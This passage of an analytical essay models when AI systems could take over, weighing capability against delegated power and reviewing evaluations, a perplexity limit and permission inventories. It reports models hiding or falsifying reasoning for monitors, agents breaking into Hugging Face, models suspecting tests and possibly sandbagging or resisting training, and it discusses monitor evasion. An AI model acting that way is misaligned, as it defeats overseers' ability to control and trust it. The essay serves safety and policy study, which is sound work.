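Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up, of about 12 times. Cotra compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring more people, however many it hired.

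The overall estimate is still rough. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers, so outsiders cannot check it.

How far the threshold might fall depends on whether the gains compound. A single doubling of the pace of AI progress would fit four years of progress into two. But if each new system speeds up the work on its successor, the pace keeps rising. Cotra calculates that extending the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year. METR's team found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

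### Models that stay inside the company

In *internal deployment*, a company uses an AI model for its own work without releasing it. Like the research agents discussed earlier, such a model has almost no delegated power in society but may have a great deal in research. By most measures of adoption, it would be at the very bottom of the chart, even while its work was making AI more capable and so moving the world to the right.

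Unreleased internal models also make it harder for outsiders to tell how capable AI has become. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see steady progress with a single jump in 2026. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) describes a debate about unreleased models, based on more than two dozen sources. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and the sources said these were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for their monitors. Some people wanted to keep future models internal, perhaps selling products based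 on them, while others wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Anthropic's answer is right about the threshold. Keeping a model internal limits what people outside the company can delegate to it, but does little to contain a system that could break out. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were unreleased models. Keeping a model internal also lets the company keep using it to build a more capable one. The company could avoid this by also keeping the model out of its research, but would then lose much of the model's value.

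Models can speed up research without being capable of taking over. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Defenders with AI of their own

Keeping the best models internal can also leave everyone else with weaker defences. This matters because better AI would need less delegated power to take over only to the extent that defenders fail to keep up.

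Suppose the effectiveness of the best AI systems doubles every six months, and the defenders rely on loyal systems that are a year old. An attacker using the newest system is two doublings ahead, which gives a q of 4 and a threshold of 20%. If automated research shortens the doubling time to three months, the same delay puts the attacker four doublings ahead, so q rises to 16 and the threshold falls to 5.9%. To keep the threshold at 20%, the defenders would have to adopt new systems within six months.

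Slow adoption therefore carries risks as well as offering protection. A power company that refuses to use AI delegates nothing to it, but must also find the flaws in its own software without AI's help. The company could adopt AI quickly for security testing and slowly for controlling the grid, although a system that tests the company's computers for weaknesses also learns how to break into them.

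AI systems lower q only while they work for the defenders. In an earlier example, loyal AI systems reduced an attacker's q from 100 to 5, which would give an attacker with 10% of the world's resources a 36% chance of winning. If the defenders' AI systems all stopped helping, q would return to 100 and the chance would rise to 92%, even before counting the resources those systems controlled. With a one-in-five chance of such a failure, the attacker's overall chance would be about 47%. Unreliable help would still be much better than none, but it could fail just when people had come to depend on it.

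Carlsmith expects a developer's earlier AI systems to help oversee its first superintelligence. The developer would have had longer to find out whether it can trust these earlier systems, but they might miss things that a more capable system was hiding.

### Whether superintelligence needs wide deployment

AI systems might not be able to become superintelligent inside a company. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that this would quickly produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Reed expects that an AI system improving itself in a data centre would get better at its own tests but not much better at most things outside.

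Reed starts from the claim that AI systems become good at what they can practise. For most jobs, there is plenty of writing about the work but hardly any record of the work itself, so training on that writing is like learning chess from commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception because the code is the work. Learning more efficiently would not help with the other jobs if the necessary data did not exist.

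Reed also doubts that simulations could fill the gap. A system practising in a simulation needs some way to tell whether it has succeeded, and automatic judges are often wrong. On one well-known programming test, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information also does not exist until people act, such as how millions of customers will respond to a product they have never seen.

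If this is right, no system could reach the lower right corner of the chart, where a superintelligence has almost no delegated power. The strong claim about superintelligence might be true but matter little in practice, because a system would have to work in thousands of companies before it became that capable. Reed concludes that policymakers may be paying too much attention to internal deployment.

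Epoch AI's findings provide some support for this. It found faster progress on three measures that mostly concern programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, and it cautions that other skills may not have sped up as much.

But hacking and AI research are also largely done on computers, and a takeover might require only a few such skills. A superb hacker could get some of the missing data from companies' private records. Wide deployment also need not give AI systems much power. A million agents negotiating hotel refunds would get a lot of practice at negotiation without controlling anything important.

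Reed also considers the objection that an AI system might leave the data centre with little experience but then learn extremely fast. Reed doubts that anyone could develop a method for learning that fast without testing it on a wide range of real problems. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how well learning carries over from one kind of problem to another, and Reed's argument depends heavily on it.

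### How quickly people hand over authority

If systems need wide deployment, either to become superintelligent or to take over at human level, much depends on how fast people adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that adoption will stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. In a passage that AI Futures Project quotes in its reply, they describe about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as judging who is likely to commit another crime. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods, largely because more complicated models are harder to test for safety. One tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

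Many people can use AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours involved it.

AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, and often don't wait for their institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. Other surveys found that the share of lawyers using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and that 51% of government employees used it at least several times a week. It also argues that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since one conversation could give a government official a tariff policy.

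These figures are good evidence that people adopt AI quickly as an adviser, but weaker evidence that they give it authority. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan has not allowed it to prescribe anything. AI advice could spread within a few years, while permission to act without approval took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is more relevant to human-level systems, which would need control of things like factories and weapons to take over. That evidence would be less reassuring if people stopped checking the advice.

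The AI Futures Project thinks the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models, and the 2026 figures on research suggest they hand over work quickly. The evidence about armed forces is thinner. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025, but the size of a contract does not show what the systems are allowed to control.

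### Three paths across the chart

The world's path across the chart depends on whether q or AI systems' share of resources grows faster. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of the world's resources and a q of 1, at which they would need 50% for even odds. The table uses invented rates to show what happens if q quadruples every year, if their share of resources doubles every year, or if both happen.

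| What grows | Years until even odds | Share of resources by then | Value of q by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability only | 3.3 | 1% | 99 |
| Delegation only | 5.6 | 50% | 1 |
| Both | 2.2 | 4.6% | 21 |

If capability grows much faster than adoption, the danger will probably appear first inside an AI company. Society would have few other AI systems to join the attacker or help the defenders. Reed considers this path impossible.

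If adoption grows much faster than capability, people will see more small failures while the systems are still weak and will have more time to improve their safeguards. But they could also lose the ability to do the work themselves, which would make it harder to take the power back once they recognised the danger.

The AI systems reach even odds soonest when delegation and capability grow together. At that point their share of the economy is 4.6% and their q is 21, which would not worry someone who thought a takeover required half the economy or a q of 99. The table also leaves out the effect of each quantity on the other, and including it would bring the date forward.

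*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a path of this last kind. A leading American company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence during 2027, while the government comes to rely on its systems. The scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, fear of falling behind China keeps the project going. People let the AI systems build a vast robot workforce, and the systems eventually kill everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company stops in time to build systems it can understand and control. The systems in the race ending are superintelligent long before they attack, so they might have succeeded with less delegated power. But they have good reason to wait, because people keep giving them more.

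The authors' forecasts have moved in both directions since then. When they published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, although their median dates were later. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of programming three to five years later than their previous model had. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, then found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

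METR's study of one company led Lifland and colleagues to change their forecasts again, and was the biggest single influence on the new ones. They calculate that the speed-up from AI in November 2026 was five months ahead of the scenario, which even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it entirely than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods produce dates for this between February 2027 and mid-2028. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

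If these dates for capability are roughly right and Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, AI systems will far surpass human researchers while most hospitals, grid operators and armies still give them little authority. People's safety would then depend mainly on how little delegated power such systems would need to take over.

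## What measuring capability can warn of

If capability gets far ahead of adoption, any warning of danger would have to come from tests of the AI systems themselves. Companies, governments and independent researchers already run such tests, and the leading developers have promised to act when a model reaches certain levels of capability.

### How people measure capability now

*Dangerous-capability evaluations* check whether a model can do particular harmful things. A tester might give a model a replica of a company's network and record how far it breaks in without help, or ask it to correct the mistakes in a procedure for growing a virus. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has studied the abilities of more than 30 leading systems in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. According to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report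 factsheet*, the institute tests systems before and after release, and developers use the results to strengthen their safeguards.

METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a person needs. It times people doing a large set of tasks, mostly in software, has models attempt the same ones, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This is the model's 50% *time horizon*. A model that solves nearly every ten-minute task, half of the four-hour tasks and almost none of the week-long ones has a horizon of four hours. The model itself may need only a few minutes for a four-hour task.

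These horizons double every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It covers public models, so it gives no direct warning about a more capable model that a company has not released.

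Developers use *capability thresholds*, set out in their published safety frameworks, to decide how to act on test results. Each threshold describes an ability and the safeguards the developer should have in place once a model has it. Developers revise their frameworks, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Company | One of its thresholds |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (as Cotra described it in November 2026) | AI progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much |
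| OpenAI (Preparedness Framework, April 2025) | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help |
| Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025) | Fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost |

None of these thresholds depends on how many customers use the model or what those customers let it do. OpenAI's phrase about human help concerns what the model can do alone rather than what anyone has authorised it to do. Google DeepMind's threshold adds a condition about cost, but a model could meet it without doing any research for the company.

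Anthropic's threshold is a partial exception because it describes a result rather than an ability. A company would not cross it by building a highly capable model that it kept away from its research, but might cross it by handing most of that research to a slightly weaker model. The threshold therefore measures capability combined with delegation inside one company, but does not cover anything outside it.

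### Why this suits the high-capability end

Ignoring adoption is reasonable if the system would need almost no delegated power. OpenAI's hacking threshold comes closest to describing the kind of capability that the argument about superintelligence depends on, because a system with that ability could use a little access to gain much more.

The same thresholds are much less informative about human-level systems. Suppose a model falls just short of all three, and over the next five years governments put it in charge of their drones, tax offices and power grids. Its test scores would stay the same, so it would not cross any threshold that would prompt anyone to stop.

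The case for acting before release is strong for very capable systems. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside the company's own tests, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power, and such agents would not need a company to release them.

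A model is also easiest to stop before release. No hospitals or power companies depend on it yet, and its developer controls every known copy. Once customers have built their work around a model, switching it off harms them, and if the developer has published the model's files, nobody can recall every copy.

Whoever stops first bears most of the competitive disadvantage. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Delaying a release also keeps the model from defenders, which is a reason to give some of them early access but a weak reason for a general release, because attackers would get the model too.

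Even tests before release may come too late if they are infrequent. Suppose a developer's best system has an effectiveness ratio, q, of 10 at one test, and q doubles every three months. Under the linear rule, the system would need 9.1% of the world's resources for even odds of taking over. If the next test is six months later, q will have reached 40 and the share it needs will have fallen to 2.4%. The developer would have to test during training, and more often as progress sped up.

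### What a score leaves out

The calculation above assumes a value for q, but no test measures q. Even the time horizon, which is in familiar units, is hard to convert into anything like it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length for most other tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

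The horizons themselves are also uncertain. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But people take different amounts of time to do the same task, and if METR's testers were systematically fast or slow by as much as people differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 10 hours could then be anything from about 4 to 23 hours. If horizons double every four months, that is an error of about five months each way, which matters a lot to anyone trying to act just before a threshold.

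Performance at real work may lag much further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from a general capability index with the length of task that models completed in OpenAI's and Google's own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap would be about 20 months of progress at the same doubling rate. The gap is too large to ignore, though some of it may come from differences in how METR and the two companies define and time a task.

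Other results suggest where the difference comes from. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement, and computers cannot automatically check the answers. The six models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee included the two at the top of its capability index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

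Planning a takeover would also require judgement, so high programming scores probably overstate how close today's models are to being able to plan one. This is less reassuring for hacking, because a break-in either works or fails and a model can practise against real software. A system with excellent hacking skills and mediocre judgement might gain extensive access and then use it badly.

The EA Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that scores can rank models but cannot show how many times better one is than another. A small rise in a score could reflect a very large gain in ability or hardly any. For some abilities, such as making scientific breakthroughs, succeeding at all matters far more than succeeding often.

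The same rise in a test score can mean very different increases in a model's chance of carrying out an attack. Suppose a model's success rate on one kind of hacking task rises from 40% to 80%. If an attack needs just one such success, the model has become twice as likely to carry it out. If the attack needs ten successes in a row, the chance rises from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 9, roughly a thousandfold increase.

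The ratio q also depends on the opponents, so researchers cannot measure it by testing a model alone. To estimate q directly, they would have to give an AI side and a human side similar resources, set them against each other, and let the human side use whatever loyal AI it would have in a real conflict. Cyber exercises could do this on a small scale, but they would give little evidence about armies or governments.

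### Why no test measures takeover ability itself

Nobody can safely run a trial takeover, and no existing evaluation measures the ability to take over as a whole. Evaluations measure parts of it, such as hacking, persuasion, deception and long-term planning. To take over, AI systems would have to combine these abilities for months against people who adapted, possibly with thousands of copies of a system acting at once.

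Tests of individual skills can still support a claim that a model is *unable* to take over. If every plausible route from its present position requires breaking into well-guarded networks, and the model reliably fails at that, it cannot take over for now, however good it is at everything else. Passing every test would not show that a model could take over, because it might still be unable to combine its skills. The tests are therefore most useful while models fail them, and they become hard to interpret as models improve.

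A claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous depends on assumptions about what the model has access to. A model does not need to be able to break into a control room if the power company has already connected it to the switches, and it does not need to be able to persuade soldiers if it commands drones. Each grant of access can remove an obstacle that the claim relied on. A developer who makes such a claim should therefore state what access the testers assumed, and someone should review the claim when customers grant the model more.

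### Models that suspect a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves much the same in a test as it would elsewhere, which has become harder to believe. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations test what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users, while capability evaluations test what it can do.

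How much this weakens the tests depends on how often the model also suspects a test in ordinary use. If it did so in 96% of real jobs, its suspicion would do little to distinguish tests from real work, and the tests could still be a fair guide. But if it suspected a test in only 10% of real jobs, it would suspect nothing in the other 90%, and only 40 of every 1,000 tests would show how it behaves in that state. If it did something dangerous in 1% of the cases where it suspected nothing, 1,000 tests would catch this 0.4 times on average.

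A model can also consider that a situation might be a test without believing that it is one, or without acting on that belief. A careful person given a strange instruction at work might wonder whether it was a security drill and then do what they would have done anyway. The 96% figure shows that testers cannot assume a model is behaving naturally, but it does not show that the model changed its behaviour because it suspected a test.

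Capability tests are more robust in one respect, since a model cannot pass a hacking test just by recognizing that it is being tested. But it could fail deliberately, which would be most dangerous with highly capable models, where a falsely low score might remove the only warning. Testers can train a model further on the task and see whether its score jumps, which would suggest that it had been holding back. It is uncertain how well this works on a very capable model, because such a model might also resist the extra training.

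Testing before release is only one layer of oversight. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, also includes monitoring models during use and investigating incidents afterwards. These later layers can show how models behave in real conditions. They help a lot with systems that would need years of growing authority to become dangerous, but much less with a system whose first serious attempt to take over might succeed.

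### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a yardstick that does not depend on how a finished model behaves in a test. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, with lower scores being better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. Researchers often use its logarithm, the *pretraining loss*, measured after the first and largest stage of a model's training. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that worked.

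In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from this first stage, so progress in prediction is the best guide to progress overall. Pachocki proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard.

A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check,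 or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text, can keep improving after models get full marks on most tests, and it picks up changes early. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on text from the company's own codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The change may be partly an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern and that OpenAI admits its test text was a small sample, though it doubts that this explains the result.

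Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. Loss does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning. Developers can easily game it by changing how they set up training or format the test. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

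The figures for four OpenAI models support the first objection.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The problem lasted for years. *Don't Worry About the Vase* finds little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart.

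Under a limit on pre-training perplexity, a developer would want its model's perplexity to look worse than it was. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to a letter that occurs there. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from honest changes in method, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

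A second worry is that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, capability could quickly jump most of the way back to its old trend. For the delegation threshold, that would be worse than steady progress to the same point, because defenders would have less time to adapt to each step. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because the delay itself is valuable and companies could improve the rules later. They would favour it much more if it also restricted the search for better methods. They also think further training could plausibly turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a perplexity limit alone would not hold capability back for long.

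Altman and Brockman's principle, a limit on AI *relative to people*, fits the threshold argument better than their yardstick, perplexity. Such a limit resembles a limit on q, and it could rise as defenders grew stronger. Perplexity contains no information about people or defenders. It also does not show which abilities a model will have. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph.

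Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring affects how long a system could gather resources before anyone intervened. The research speed-up is partly a measure of delegation, because it depends on how much of the research a company has handed to AI. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, which would make its figures harder to manipulate.

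## What measuring delegation can warn of, and how to weigh it against capability

Governments and AI companies publish a lot of data about how widely people use AI. Much less is known about what people let AI systems do, which matters more for whether a takeover could succeed.

### How many businesses use AI

The most frequent official figures come from the US Census Bureau, which asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the share answering yes rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The latest figure, for the two weeks to November 1, is 25.0%. Large businesses use AI more. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated an average of 40.7% for those with at least 250 staff.

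The question has changed twice, which makes long-term comparisons difficult. Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 12% of large businesses said yes that September. By February 2026, about 30% said yes to a broader question, though much of the increase probably came from the new wording. Since October 2026, because of an executive order, the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", described in the survey as the new name for AI. The term covers any AI system, including a simple chatbot, so the 25% of businesses that report using it are not using superintelligence as defined here.

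Other surveys give very different figures. St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September, over twice the Census figure. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. The UK's Office for National Statistics estimates that 35% of businesses with at least ten staff used AI in June 2026, up from 12% in late 2023. In the EU, the figure was 20% in 2025, ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

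Some of the differences come from who answers the survey. The ONS suggests that executives give higher figures because they consider whether the firm uses AI anywhere. But 55% of employees in Britain say they use AI for work or education, and some of them may be handing tasks to AI without their employer's knowledge.

Most of this use is shallow. Only 10% of the UK businesses that use AI say they use it extensively. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years.

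In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) asked American businesses what they used AI for. The most common answers were sales and marketing (52% of businesses that used AI), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Businesses were least likely to use it for production, distribution and sourcing, which human-level systems would need to control to keep an economy running after a takeover. Two thirds used AI only to help workers with their tasks. Only about 10% of the businesses contacted replied, so these figures could be quite inaccurate.

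The 45% figure for strategy could matter more than it seems, because the survey can't distinguish a manager who asks a chatbot for ideas from one who does whatever it recommends.

The headline figures can also mislead anyone worried about a takeover. The share of businesses using AI goes up if a thousand bakeries start using it to write advertisements, but not if a power company that already uses AI lets it disconnect lines without approval.

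### How much autonomy people give agents

Agents are still a small part of business AI use in official surveys. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that 80% of businesses neither used AI nor planned to, and another 5% planned to but didn't yet. Of the roughly 15% that used AI, 7% used agents, which is about 1% of all businesses.

AI companies can see more of what agents do. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks whether people work through tasks with its Claude model or delegate them to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify nearly a million individual actions by customers' agents, such as running code or sending a message.

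| What the researchers measured | Share of actions |
|---|---|
| The agent had at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions | 80% |
| A person was involved in some way | 73% |
| A person was involved, on the simplest tasks | 87% |
| A person was involved, on highly complex tasks | 67% |
| The action seemed irreversible | 0.8% |

Human involvement is probably lower than measured, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to find and undo.

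The study also followed people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. New users let it work without their approval of each action in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The researchers think these users were moving from approving every action to watching and intervening when necessary.

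That is a sensible way to catch ordinary mistakes, but it protects less well against a system that hides what it is doing. It also takes a lot of attention. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents there were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

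People can give a system more autonomy without the system improving. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches that Claude Code worked without stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The growth was steady, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. This suggests that it came partly from growing trust and more ambitious tasks, which tests of the models would not have detected.

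According to Anthropic's later study of programming, the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of agent activity more than doubled after late 2025. The autonomy figures from early 2026 may therefore already be too low.

Averages are also a poor guide to rare but important deployments. About 8,000 actions in the sample (0.8%) seemed irreversible, and the researchers could not always tell real actions from tests. They also left out any type of action that too few customers performed. A country may have only one company running its national electricity grid, so the deployments most relevant to a takeover are among the most likely to be missing.

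The AI Agent Index, compiled by academic researchers, describes what deployed agent products can do and what their developers disclose about safety. But the same product can book meetings for one customer and manage a factory for another, so these descriptions don't show how much power each customer has delegated. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, proposes inspecting the code that runs an agent and scoring it on impact and oversight. An inspector could use this method on each customer's version without running it.

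### What an inventory of permissions would record

None of these sources measures all three things that matter most for a takeover: how much authority AI systems have, which critical systems they can reach, and how hard they would be to remove. An inventory of permissions in critical sectors could record these directly. It might start with the sectors EU law treats as highly critical, including energy, transport, banking, health and water. Stix and colleagues would also count the military and AI research as high-stakes.

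The table shows what one entry might look like for an AI system at an invented power company.

| What the inventory records | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and supplier | A leading model, inside another company's control software |
| What it can reach | Switches and generators in one region |
| What it may do without approval | Disconnect lines serving up to 50,000 homes |
| How quickly people would notice a problem | Within 30 minutes |
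| How often people overrule it | 3 times in 10,000 decisions |
| Who can give it more permissions | The head of operations |
| Who can take permissions away | Nobody named |
| Time needed to return to manual control | Six hours, last practised 14 months ago |
| What else would fail with it | Water pumps and two hospitals |

Several of these entries address weaknesses that Carlucci and colleagues found in AI developers' published safety plans, including the failure to name anyone who would narrow an agent's use. They also questioned whether a 30-minute delay in monitoring is short enough, given how fast agents act. At one action a second, an agent could take 1,800 actions before anyone looked.

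Dependence would be the hardest part to record, because it often comes from changes in how people work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around AI, and the companies described few layoffs but less hiring. A company like this might be able to switch its AI off today, while experienced staff still remember the old way of working, but not after they retire. The best measure would be a drill in which the company works without AI for a day and records what stops working.

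The inventory would need to cover whole sectors, because separate company records could hide a shared weakness. Suppose ten equally large power companies run a country's grid, and each lets an AI system control a fifth of its part. Each company's entry would look the same whether the ten systems were unrelated or all used the same model. But a revolt by one unrelated system would affect 2% of the country's grid, while a revolt by a shared model could affect 20%.

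A complete inventory would also be dangerous if it leaked. A hacker, or an AI system looking for more access, could use it to learn which systems were worth breaking into and how long people would take to notice. Regulators could reduce this risk by keeping the most sensitive entries on computers with no network connection, though this would make those entries harder to compare.

### The case for starting with permissions

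Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research advise starting with deployment contexts, affordances and permissions because several things about capability are uncertain. Experts disagree about which capabilities a loss of control would require and about what those capabilities consist of, such as whether a system would have to be able to copy itself. Even if experts agreed on a list, nobody would know what level of each capability is dangerous, or how to treat a system that is moderately good at several.

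A company can decide whether an agent needs access to email without settling any of this. Stix and colleagues suggest asking whether each affordance is necessary for the task, what else the agent could do with it, and how failures could spread to other systems. They would repeat the review regularly and whenever the risks changed. They would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

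The main objection is that limits on permissions do little to stop a system that can obtain access on its own. Stix and colleagues describe their approach as complementary to work on capabilities. They doubt that their approach will be enough in the long run, partly because people will want to give more capable systems more to do.

The earlier example of granted and acquired access shows when a limit stops working. If a takeover requires 1,000 units of access and regulators allow AI systems no more than 100, the limit works only while the systems can multiply what they receive by less than 10. A limit of 10 units would work for any multiplier below 100. Stricter limits therefore protect people for longer, but any fixed limit works only while capability stays below a certain level, and a regulator who never tested the systems would not know when they had reached it.

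### Two ways to reach the threshold

Two invented cases show what each kind of monitoring would detect. In both, AI systems have only the resources people have given them. Under the linear rule, they have even odds of taking over once their share of the world's resources reaches 1 ÷ (1 + q), where q is the effectiveness ratio.

In case A, q stays at 1, so the threshold stays at 50%, while delegation rises from 5% to 30% over five years. In case B, delegation stays at 3%, while q rises from 3 to 100.

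| Year | Case A: delegation | Case A: chance of takeover | Case B: q | Case B: threshold for even odds | Case B: chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 3 | 25% | 8% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 6 | 14% | 16% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% | 12 | 7.7% | 27% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 25 | 3.8% | 44% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | 50 | 2.0% | 61% |
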